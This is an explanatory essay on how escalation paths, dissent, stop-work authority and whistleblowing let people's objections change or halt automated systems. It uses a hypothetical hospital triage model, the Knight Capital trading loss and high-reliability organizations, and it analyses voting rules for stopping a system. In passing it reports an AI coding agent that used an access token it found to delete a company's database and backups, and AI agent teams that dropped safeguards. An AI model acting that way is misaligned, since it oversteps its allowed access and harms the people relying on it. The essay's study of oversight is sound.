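# Organizational channels that let members' reasons change what an automated system does

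## What does it mean for an automated system to respond to people's reasons?

An automated system is software or a machine that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human action in each case. Employers use such systems to score job applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and airliners use them to avoid midair collisions. The people who build, run or work beside these systems often learn things the designers did not know, such as that the software misjudges a group of people or that a rule no longer makes sense. Whether that knowledge changes the system depends on the organization. An engineer may have a manager to take the concern to, a right to record an objection, the authority to halt the work, or a regulator to write to. Without any of these, the system usually stays the same.

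An organizational channel is an established route by which a member's reason can change what the automated system does. A member is anyone working inside the organization that builds or uses the system, including contractors. Such channels are older than AI. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have them, and they are a familiar feature of high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than one would expect from the hazards. The channels rest on the idea that conduct should vary with the reasons for and against it, which philosophers of free will have examined most carefully.

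### Guidance control

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, argues that people can be morally responsible for their actions even if everything they do has prior causes. In their view, responsibility requires "guidance control", which a person has over an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. The mechanism is whatever process in the person actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, a phobia, or the effect of a drug.

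Responding to reasons takes receptivity, the ability to recognize a reason, and reactivity, the ability to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to its entry on free will and determinism, illustrates both with Matilda, who needs money but is enjoying her waltz too much to stop for $100. She would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but for no other sum, not even $1,001, her behaviour would hardly look like a response to reasons, so Fischer and Ravizza require a coherent pattern of responses, though not a perfect one. If Matilda hears that her mother has had a serious accident and keeps waltzing while admitting that she ought to help, she is receptive to that reason but does not react to it. She still has guidance control, and so is open to blame, provided she responds to a sane range of other reasons.

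The formal requirement is stricter about recognizing reasons (receptivity) than about acting on them (reactivity). As Cyr describes it in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, receptivity must be moderate, which means the mechanism must show an understandable pattern of recognizing reasons, some of them moral, across a range of possible circumstances. Reactivity need only be weak, which means that in at least one possible circumstance the person would recognize a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This weak requirement suits a theory of blame, because if responsibility required people to act on every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible for it. It suits a hospital or a power station much less well, because the aim there is to get hazards fixed.

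The mechanism must also be the person's own, and people make it their own by taking responsibility for it. This means they see that their choices have effects, accept that others may fairly resent or thank them for those effects, and base both beliefs on the evidence. Fischer and Ravizza added this condition because a victim of brainwashing might respond well to reasons through a process that somebody else installed. Critics have asked why a manipulator could not also install the right beliefs about responsibility, and the question is still debated.

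### From a person to a sociotechnical system

Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons in the 2010s wanted to preserve "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* by broadening Fischer and Ravizza's concept of a mechanism. When a commander acts through a drone, the process that produces the action includes the drone, its operators, their screens and the procedures they follow. The theory therefore applies to the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the automated system together with the people, rules and organization that build, run and correct it. Having a "human in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control, because that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on, with too little information to judge what the machine is doing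 and no influence over the part of it that matters morally.

For an automated system, responsiveness to reasons is a condition called tracking. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, say that a system tracks a reason when a change in that reason would change what the system does. The system need not understand anything. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but stays still when only the humidity changes.

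Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the "would" in that definition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if they would have believed differently had the facts been different. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system can therefore produce a run of good results while tracking the wrong thing. On their account, the system has to track both the relevant facts and the relevant human moral reasons, so that a change in either changes what it does.

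Ownership becomes a condition called tracing. At least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

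Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, added a distinction between proximal and distal reasons that is useful for organizations. Proximal reasons are tied to a single action, like a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and longer-term, such as plans, values, norms, or the wish to get home safely. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognize, and the driver died. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it tracked his proximal reasons. But once he had stopped paying attention, it could not serve his wish to get home safely, for instance by slowing down and pulling over when he ignored its repeated warnings. Much of what an organization's members know about its software is distal, because it concerns how the software ought to treat a whole class of cases.

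Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. On this theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under control and is culpable for that reason. The theory also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) treats this question as one of the theory's main unsolved difficulties.

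### The gap between the members and the system

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks the patients on its wards, hour by hour, by how urgently someone should look at them. Nurses and doctors work down the list. Three times in a month, a dialysis patient near the bottom of the list turns out to be seriously ill, and a nurse notices that the model ranks dialysis patients too low. She suspects, correctly, that it gives too little weight to abnormal blood results in people whose results are always abnormal.

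The ward doctor agrees with the nurse and starts seeing dialysis patients first. The ward manager agrees too, but has no say over software. The hospital's data analyst could adjust the ranking, but has permission only to keep it running. The company that developed the model would gladly correct it, but receives only a quarterly accuracy figure for all patients together, and a few dozen people on dialysis are too few to change that figure noticeably. The chief medical officer is responsible for the model's use and would suspend it for these patients today if she knew about the problem, but she has seen the accuracy figure and thinks well of the model. All of these people accept the nurse's reason, or would if they heard it, and are willing to act, yet the model still ranks dialysis patients exactly as it did before.

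A system can therefore fail to respond to reasons even when the people in it do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that every element of a system, including its people, should respond to reasons, and that each element should also be able to recognize and respond to the reasons that other elements supply. The hospital meets the first condition well and the second poorly. It also fails on tracing, much as the weapon's programmers and commanders did, because the nurse understands the model's limits but the chief medical officer carries the responsibility.

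Part of the trouble may be how people inside an organization come to see their work. Hormio observes in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors* that members of a university or a corporation can recognize moral considerations and take account of new ones, while the collective frames their thinking. In the hospital, that frame could be a job description. If the analyst sees the job as keeping the ranking running, a complaint about dialysis patients seems like someone else's responsibility.

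A similar gap opens in organizations made up entirely of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with teams of them. Dividing the work left each agent with a narrow sub-problem, and constraints that nobody had written into the sub-task tended to be lost. When asked to build a news recommendation system, single agents mostly combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards, whereas teams mostly left explicit safeguards out. Some agents noticed problems, but this information often failed to spread. Software agents are a loose analogy for nurses and analysts, who can at least talk to each other informally. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that division of labour alone can produce the gap, without laziness or bad faith.

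The people caught in the gap can also be blamed for failures. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the human closest to a system, who takes the blame for failures produced by the wider sociotechnical system. If a dialysis patient dies, the nurse may be blamed rather than the analyst because the nurse was at the bedside. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that a role has control only if it comes with an effective way to intervene. Without one, the organization has someone to blame for a failure but no way to prevent it.

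### A test for a channel

The definition of tracking suggests a test for whether a channel exists: if the member's reason had been different, would the system have behaved differently because of it? In the hospital, the model would have ranked dialysis patients just as it does now even if the nurse had looked into the ranking and found nothing wrong. Its behaviour does not depend on what she found, so no channel runs from her to it, even if the hospital provides feedback forms.

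The words "because of it" exclude luck. If the developer's next routine update happened to fix the fault, the nurse's problem would be solved, but there would still be no channel. Like the wolf classifier, the hospital would have reached the right answer through a process that didn't respond to what made the answer right.

For the ranking to respond to reasons, sound objections must tend to change it and unsound ones must tend not to. Somebody therefore has to weigh the objections, because a hospital that changed the ranking whenever anyone complained would be responding to complaints regardless of their merit. A member's objection can fail even when the channel is good. If a committee examines the nurse's three cases and finds an innocent explanation, the channel has worked, as long as stronger evidence would have led the committee to act.

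To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza hold the actual mechanism fixed and vary the reasons that bear on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story in which Frank Zappa plays the banjo while Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon, stands ready to make him continue if he shows any sign of stopping. Frank never wavers, so Garcia never acts. To test Frank's own mechanism, the philosopher leaves Garcia out and asks whether Frank would have put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to play the guitar instead. This works for judging Frank's responsibility, but a test of an organization has to include people in Garcia's position. If a director would quash any objection that would delay a product, but has never had to, the director is still part of the sociotechnical system. A test that left the director out would pass a channel that would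 fail the first time someone raised such an objection.

Weak reactivity is too low a standard, because a hospital would meet it even if it would correct its model in only one conceivable circumstance, such as the nurse's brother chairing the board. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond on a sufficient number of occasions, and they let that number depend on the setting, with more required of a service robot in health care than of one in a shop. They give no formula, and it is hard to see how there could be one. But the Matilda example provides a minimum. Changing the ranking in response to a senior doctor's evidence but not a nurse's identical evidence would be about as rational as stopping for $1,000 and refusing $1,001.

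### Escalation, dissent, stop-work and whistleblowing

An escalation path is a defined sequence of people who pass a concern along until it reaches someone with authority to act. In the hospital, it might run from the nurse to the ward manager to the chief medical officer. It works only if each person passes the concern on in a form the next can use.

Formal dissent is a recorded disagreement that the organization must answer but need not accept. A veto is stronger because it prevents a decision from taking effect until someone resolves the objection or lawfully overrules it. A kidney specialist on the committee that approves new software could have the right to use either.

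Stop-work authority is the right, and often the duty, of any worker to halt an activity that seems unsafe. With it, the nurse could suspend the ranking for dialysis patients and argue about it afterwards.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, either to another office inside the organization or to an outside body such as a regulator. It can let a reason be heard when a manager would have blocked it. The recipient may have no direct power over the software, and can then change it only by putting pressure on the people who control it.

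### Overrides and system changes

Channels also differ in whether they produce an override or a system change. An override is a human decision that replaces the automated system's output in one case. A system change alters the model, rule, threshold or permitted use, and so affects later cases. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, pilots normally defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they may overrule it in certain circumstances, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overruling that plane's system. The override may save both aircraft, but it doesn't change how the equipment will behave on the next flight.

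The ward doctor who sees dialysis patients first is overriding the model's ranking every morning. This helps her patients, but it doesn't help dialysis patients on other wards, or her own when a colleague who doesn't know about the problem covers for her. It may also help to hide the fault, because a patient she catches early never shows up as one of the model's failures.

Baum and colleagues make a closely related distinction for AI agents, between intervening in single actions and revising the standing "normative agenda", the rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions under which an agent works. They imagine an AI secretary that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason specific to that request, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for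 supervision, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would be dismayed by the pattern, yet no single refusal looks wrong enough to reverse. To correct the pattern, she has to look at the week's refusals together and then change the secretary's instructions.

An override can pass the counterfactual test, but only for a single case. If the doctor had judged a patient differently, that patient would have waited longer. If any clinician can override the ranking but nobody can get it corrected, the hospital responds only to reasons about particular patients. The nurse's reason is about the model, so it has to reach someone who can change the model or restrict its use.

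## How does an objection become a change, and who should be able to stop the system?

The nurse's discovery will correct the hospital's ranking model only if five things happen in order. She has to notice that the model ranks dialysis patients too low and tell someone. Her objection has to reach a person with authority to change or suspend the model, and that person has to judge it correctly. The change then has to come in time to prevent the harm.

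### Five steps and their product

Each step has a probability of succeeding, given that the earlier steps succeeded. For speaking, for example, it is the chance that a nurse who has noticed the fault will mention it. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is the product of these probabilities, even if the steps influence each other.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for noticing a fault, 0.5 for speaking up, 0.7 for reaching someone with authority, 0.6 for a correct judgement and 0.7 for a timely change. None of these illustrative values looks very low, but their product is 0.118, so the hospital would act in time on about 12% of the faults its nurses could have caught.

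If the hospital persuaded every nurse who notices a fault to speak, the 0.5 would become 1 and the chance of success would double to about 24%. About three quarters of the faults would still go uncorrected. Perfecting any other step would achieve less, because speaking was the weakest. Perfect judgement would raise the chance of success to 20%, and perfect noticing would raise it only to 15%. Adding 0.1 to all five probabilities would do as much good as perfect willingness to speak. To succeed nine times in ten, the hospital would need the five probabilities to average about 98%.

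Even 24% may be too high, because changing one step can affect later ones. Some of the nurses who used to keep quiet may have had weaker evidence, and a chief medical officer who receives twice as many objections has less time for each.

Reaching someone with authority may itself take several steps. If two managers in turn must pass an objection up, and each passes on 84% of the sound objections they hear, a sound objection has about a 0.7 chance of getting through. A third such manager would lower that chance to 0.59.

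The product describes a single attempt, but people can try again. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a health-care team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more power. Most were rejected at first, but 49 ideas that had seemed rejected were eventually implemented. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a broken channel than it looks. But reviving an idea takes time, and the model keeps ranking patients in the meantime.

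### Delay as a separate way to fail

Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants count lateness separately from other failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS-ECA method divides an operating crew's response to an emergency into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. It estimates Pc, the probability that the crew fails at one of these functions even with enough time, and Pt, the probability that the response takes longer than the time available. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

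In the hospital, the four steps before the change have a 16.8% chance of all succeeding, so Pc is 0.832. Pt is 0.3, and the formula gives the same 88% chance of failure as before. Separating the two terms shows that better judgement cannot make up for a process that is too slow.

Averages can hide this danger. Suppose the hospital takes three weeks on average to correct a fault, and the next patient comes to harm after four weeks on average. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of nine and ten days, the correction comes too late about 30% of the time, despite the average margin of a week. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on nuclear plant crews, warns that single estimates of response time can conceal this kind of risk.

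The faster harm accumulates, the faster a channel needs to be. Three weeks might be quick enough for a fault that endangers one patient a year. If the fault endangered three dialysis patients a month, about two more would be in danger before the correction arrived. A three-week process is much too slow for software that does damage every minute.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

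The program was an order router, which took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed, because Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check.

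At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stocks, which it would have to buy back.

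Knight had 89 minutes of warning but failed to notice it. Once the market was open, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop the router. The technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

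Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. An escalation path that took an hour could have prevented the loss if someone had raised the alarm at 8:01, but would have been useless at 9:30. The SEC concluded that acting on the emails could have prevented the disaster, as could double-checking the installation. The emails' importance is easier to see in hindsight, since staff usually ignored such messages. Knight had less excuse for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and for not telling its technologists when to disconnect it from the market. One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

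Ten months earlier, one of Knight's desks had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system responsible but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In terms of the five steps, an objection had produced too narrow a change.

The failed repair shows that correcting a system can require more knowledge than stopping it. The technologists had to know why the router was misbehaving to correct it, but they could disconnect it as soon as they knew that it was misbehaving. Stopping a system first lets people limit the harm before they complete the slow steps of investigating and correcting the problem.

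Some harm happens too fast for anyone to object. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that runs a rental-management platform. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder said the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file, as Ticong reports in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026). A member's reason could have helped only if it had already changed what the agent could do, for instance by keeping the backups out of its reach.

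### How many people should have to agree to a stop?

If any one person can stop a system, real hazards are more likely to lead to a stop, but so are mistakes. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the standard model of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the structure of an organization determines how their errors combine.

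In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers approves it, while a hierarchy requires both to approve. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Neither structure is better in general. If each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 96% of the good projects and 51% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 64% of the good and 9% of the bad.

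A hierarchy and a polyarchy treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree. In the discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) therefore choose between them by asking whether projects with mixed reviews are worth undertaking on average. If they are, the organization should be a polyarchy.

The model applies to stopping a system if we treat the stop as the project. A rule that lets anyone stop the system is then a polyarchy. (If the project were keeping the system running, the same rule would be a hierarchy, because running would need everyone's consent.) Suppose n reviewers judge independently, and each calls for a stop with probability d when there is a hazard and f when there is none. If any one of them can stop the system, it stops with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ when there is a hazard and 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ when there is none.

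When five reviewers each detect 30% of hazards and raise false alarms in 2% of safe cases, the any-one rule catches 83% of hazards and stops the system in 10% of safe cases. A majority rule, which requires three reviewers to agree, catches only 16% of hazards but stops the system in fewer than 0.01% of safe cases. The majority rule catches fewer hazards than a single reviewer would, because each reviewer misses most hazards and three rarely detect the same one.

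To choose between the rules, an organization needs to know how common hazards are and what each error costs. Suppose that 1% of cases are hazardous and that each missed hazard costs 1,000. Suppose also that a stop prevents the whole loss and costs nothing when it is justified. If D is the share of hazards that a rule catches, F the share of safe cases that it stops, and c the cost of a false stop, the expected loss per case is

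0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − D) + 0.99 × c × F.

| Rule | Hazards caught | False stops in safe cases | Loss per case, c = 5 | Loss per case, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop it | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Any one of five | 83% | 10% | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Any two of five | 47% | 0.4% | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Majority (three of five) | 16% | under 0.01% | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Letting anyone stop the system is clearly best when a false stop causes a loss of 5. The majority rule does better once that loss exceeds about 70, and at 100, letting anyone stop the system is even worse than having no way to stop it.

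This is because a lone objection is weak evidence of a hazard. Hazards are rare, so even careful reviewers raise many false alarms for each real one. With these numbers, when exactly one of the five reviewers calls for a stop, the probability of a real hazard is only about 4%. Stopping then prevents a loss of 38 on average, which is worthwhile if a false stop causes a loss of 5 but not if it causes a loss of 100. When exactly two call for a stop, the probability of a hazard rises to 45%.

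That jump explains why the two-of-five rule does best when a false stop costs 100. With these numbers, it has the lowest cost of any rule in the table when a false stop costs between about 40 and about 800. Other work also favours rules between the extremes. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research in which intermediate forms achieve trade-offs that neither pure form can, but require consulting more people.

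An organization can also limit the disruption from a mistaken stop by letting people suspend only part of the system. If the nurse mistakenly suspends the ranking for dialysis patients alone, a few people get some extra checks, whereas a mistaken suspension for the whole hospital disrupts every ward. It makes sense to let any nurse order the narrow suspension and to require a second person for the broad one.

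### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the time it takes to reach agreement. The system stops at the first objection under the any-one rule, but only at the third under a majority rule. At Knight, each minute spent looking for a second signature would have cost about $10 million. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, note that a committee whose members all review a project at once can decide faster than a hierarchy that passes it from one level to the next. An escalation path is a hierarchy in this sense, so each new level adds delay as well as another chance of rejection.

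The calculation also assumes that people judge the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz show in the 1985 paper that they may not. Reviewers in a hierarchy can be lenient because someone else will check what they approve. In a polyarchy, nobody checks a reviewer's approval, so each reviewer should demand stronger evidence. A nurse who can halt the ranking alone might likewise be more cautious than one whose objection is only a vote.

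Suppose this caution halves each reviewer's false-alarm rate to 0.01 and lowers the detection rate to 0.2. The any-one rule would then catch 67% of hazards and stop 5% of safe cases. If each false stop counts as a loss of 100, the loss per case would fall from 11.2 to 8.1, slightly below the majority rule's 8.4. How much caution the authority to stop produces would have to be measured, and if it produced too much, nobody would ever use the authority.

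### When reviewers think alike

The biggest assumption is that reviewers err independently. Colleagues often have the same training, look at the same screens and trust the same figures. At Knight, the 97 emails went to a group of people who generally did not review such messages, so adding more people with the same habit to the list would have made little difference.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of shared error among AI reviewers that applies equally well to people. With some probability, all the reviewers share one judgement, and otherwise each judges independently. If the five reviewers share a judgement half the time, the any-one rule catches 57% of hazards instead of 83%, and its false stops fall from 10% of safe cases to 6%. The majority rule now catches 23% of hazards, but its false stops rise from under 0.01% to 1%, because a single shared mistake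 can produce a majority.

The ranking of the two rules stays the same in this example. Letting anyone stop the system still gives the smaller loss per case when a false stop counts as a loss of 5 (4.6 against 7.7) and the larger loss when it counts as 100 (10.1 against 8.7), but the gap narrows at both values. If the hospital's five reviewers always share a judgement, every rule gives the same result as one reviewer, with 30% of hazards caught and false stops in 2% of safe cases.

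*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. When the same model voted repeatedly, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three votes barely helped. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the paper's underlying scale. At that correlation, in the paper's basic model, a majority of reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong in about 14% of cases, however many reviewers voted. If their errors were independent, the figure would approach zero as reviewers were added.

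Li and Hai also tested choosing the number of votes required according to the harm from each kind of error, instead of defaulting to a majority. This reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale, even when they assumed independent errors. Accounting for correlations between errors reduced it only a little further, to 50.8. These were benchmark tasks with known answers, and hospital staff may share errors to a different degree. Still, the result suggests that an organization with only a rough idea of how alike its reviewers are can gain a good deal from estimating how much harm its false stops and missed hazards do.

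Correlation also affects who should be able to stop the system. In the hospital, five managers who rely on the developer's quarterly accuracy figure would probably all miss the dialysis problem. Five nurses on different wards see different patients, and a kidney specialist sees blood results that the managers never look at. Giving some of these clinicians the authority to stop the ranking would add more evidence than giving it to a sixth manager, who would mostly rely on the same figure.

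## What do high-reliability organizations do, and is that why they are safe?

On a US Navy aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck can halt flight operations without asking anyone. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described this rule in the 1980s while studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which did dangerous work every day and rarely had accidents. Several writers on AI now recommend imitating these organizations. That makes sense only if the organizations' practices explain their good safety records, and the evidence for that is weaker than their reputation suggests.

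### A puzzle about accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some technologies. These systems are interactively complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it. Yet some organizations running hazardous technology seemed far safer than his theory predicted. At Berkeley, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin set out to learn how.

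As Bourrier recounts in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (2011), the project's researchers deliberately picked three organizations they already regarded as exceptionally reliable: the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two Navy carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. They later added a nuclear plant. The label "high-reliability organization" originally covered only organizations from which society demanded failure-free operation. People now apply it to almost any organization that does risky work, and many organizations want it for their public image.

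### The flight deck

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what the team saw aboard Navy aircraft carriers. Aircraft take off and land in quick succession on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs, and many of the crew are about 20 years old. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months, and half the officers leave each year. The Navy copes by training people constantly. All but the most junior are both teaching someone and learning from someone else, and veteran petty officers carry what they know from ship to ship.

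The ship has a steep formal chain of command, but events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult it. Even the lowest-ranking sailor there therefore has both the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations when circumstances call for it. Superiors may later review and even criticize the decision, but they do not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. This protection counters the caution that might otherwise keep sailors from using their authority. Rochlin and colleagues describe this practice but do not count how often sailors stopped operations or how often they were right.

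They do give numbers for another practice, having many people check the same task. Before each landing, the crew must set four engines that control the cables that catch the aircraft, based on its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the crew calls out the settings. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew members thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings, though the estimate relies on the crew members' memories.

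A sailor who waves off a landing overrides that one landing without changing the procedure for the next. Changing the procedure takes longer. Young officers arrive with new ideas, old petty officers argue for tradition, and the Navy tends to change its methods only after some unit has demonstrated and documented an improvement. Objections seem to have had less influence on bigger decisions such as the schedule, which the right to stop a landing did not cover. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy a "can-do" organization that hates to admit it is not ready. When it saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, the crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, and the researchers judged the risks to be visibly higher.

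### Who decides in an emergency

In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) drew a more general account from such studies, based on how people in these organizations pay attention. In *Managing the Unexpected*, a short article for managers, Weick and Sutcliffe recommend five practices. People should treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, and practise recovering from surprises. In a crisis, they should also let whoever has the most relevant expertise take the lead, regardless of rank, which Weick and Sutcliffe call "deference to expertise".

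Deferring to expertise differs from the flight deck rule that anyone can stop a landing. The Navy can allow this because stopping a system takes less knowledge than fixing it, as the failed repair at Knight Capital showed. An organization that defers to expertise has to find the one or two people who know what to do next. Dietterich explains in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that the 1999 version of the practice tried to do this by spreading news of an anomaly throughout the organization, instead of along a fixed reporting path, in the hope that the right expert would see it. In the hospital with the faulty ranking model, the nurse's observation about dialysis patients would reach the kidney specialist, the data analyst and the chief medical officer together. But Knight's 97 warning emails also went to a whole group, and nobody acted on them. Broadcasting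 a concern works only if the recipients think reading it is part of their job.

Weick and Sutcliffe's book, also called *Managing the Unexpected* (2007), illustrates what happens when the authority to decide stays with a supervisor. In May 2000, firefighters lit a controlled burn at Cerro Grande in New Mexico. It burned more actively than expected, and around midnight the man in charge, Mike Powell, sent most of his exhausted crew home. At 3 a.m. he asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters at 7. The dispatcher said he couldn't approve the request until his supervisor came in at 7. After an argument about who would pay, the crew arrived at 11, and two hours later the fire escaped. Strong winds then drove it into Los Alamos. The fire burned down 235 homes there and caused $1 billion in damage overall.

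Powell knew more about the fire than the dispatcher did, and a rule that let him summon help might have brought the crew four hours sooner, though it is hard to know whether that would have contained the fire. He had also underestimated the burn beforehand because he used the wrong rating scale, which someone had posted online. The correct scale might have rated the burn too complex for him to direct, and it is difficult to defer to expertise when the organization is wrong about who has enough of it.

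### Evidence from hospitals

Stories like this one can illustrate a theory but cannot test it. Hospitals are better for testing it because there are many of them and their errors are common enough to count. *Creating Highly Reliable Health Care* (Vogus and Iacobucci, 2016) combined archival data with a survey of 1,685 nurses and 95 nurse managers in 95 hospital units. Units that made more use of "reliability-enhancing work practices" had fewer medication errors and fewer patient falls. The association was partly mediated by how respectfully nurses treated each other and how closely they attended, as a group, to what might go wrong. One of the practices was plainly a channel, a mechanism for front-line employees to recommend changes to the organization.

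The result is evidence for the theory, because the survey could have contradicted it. But a survey like this compares units as they are, and they may differ in other ways. A ward with enough staff might have time both to consult its nurses and to check its drug doses. Fewer errors could also lead to more consultation, since a manager who spends less time dealing with errors has more time to ask for suggestions. And because the practices occur together, the association does not show how much the channel contributes by itself.

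The number of nurses, 1,685, also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Patients' safety varies by unit, so the comparison has only 95 cases. With 95 cases, a simple correlation of about 0.2 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it accounts for only 4% of the variation between units. A significant association can therefore be too small to matter much to patients.

Vogus and Iacobucci also found that "organizational citizenship behavior", or helping out beyond the formal job, was associated with more medication errors and falls. Perhaps helpful nurses get distracted from their own patients, or badly run units need more helping out. If the error counts depend on nurses' own reports, conscientious nurses might also report more of their mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could introduce the work practices on randomly chosen wards and compare those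 wards with others still waiting to adopt them.

Measuring how far a hospital has adopted the practices does not show that they work. PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US health agency, describes a trial of a tool for measuring adoption at six Veterans Health Administration hospitals. The tool could tell the hospitals apart, but how it might guide a hospital towards highly reliable performance remained a question for further research.

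### Cases chosen for their good records

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the engineer Nancy Leveson and three co-authors made the most thorough criticism of the original studies. They object that the Berkeley group selected organizations by their results. Even if every safe organization trains its staff constantly, training cannot explain the difference in safety if accident-prone organizations train just as much, and a study of safe organizations alone cannot show whether they do.

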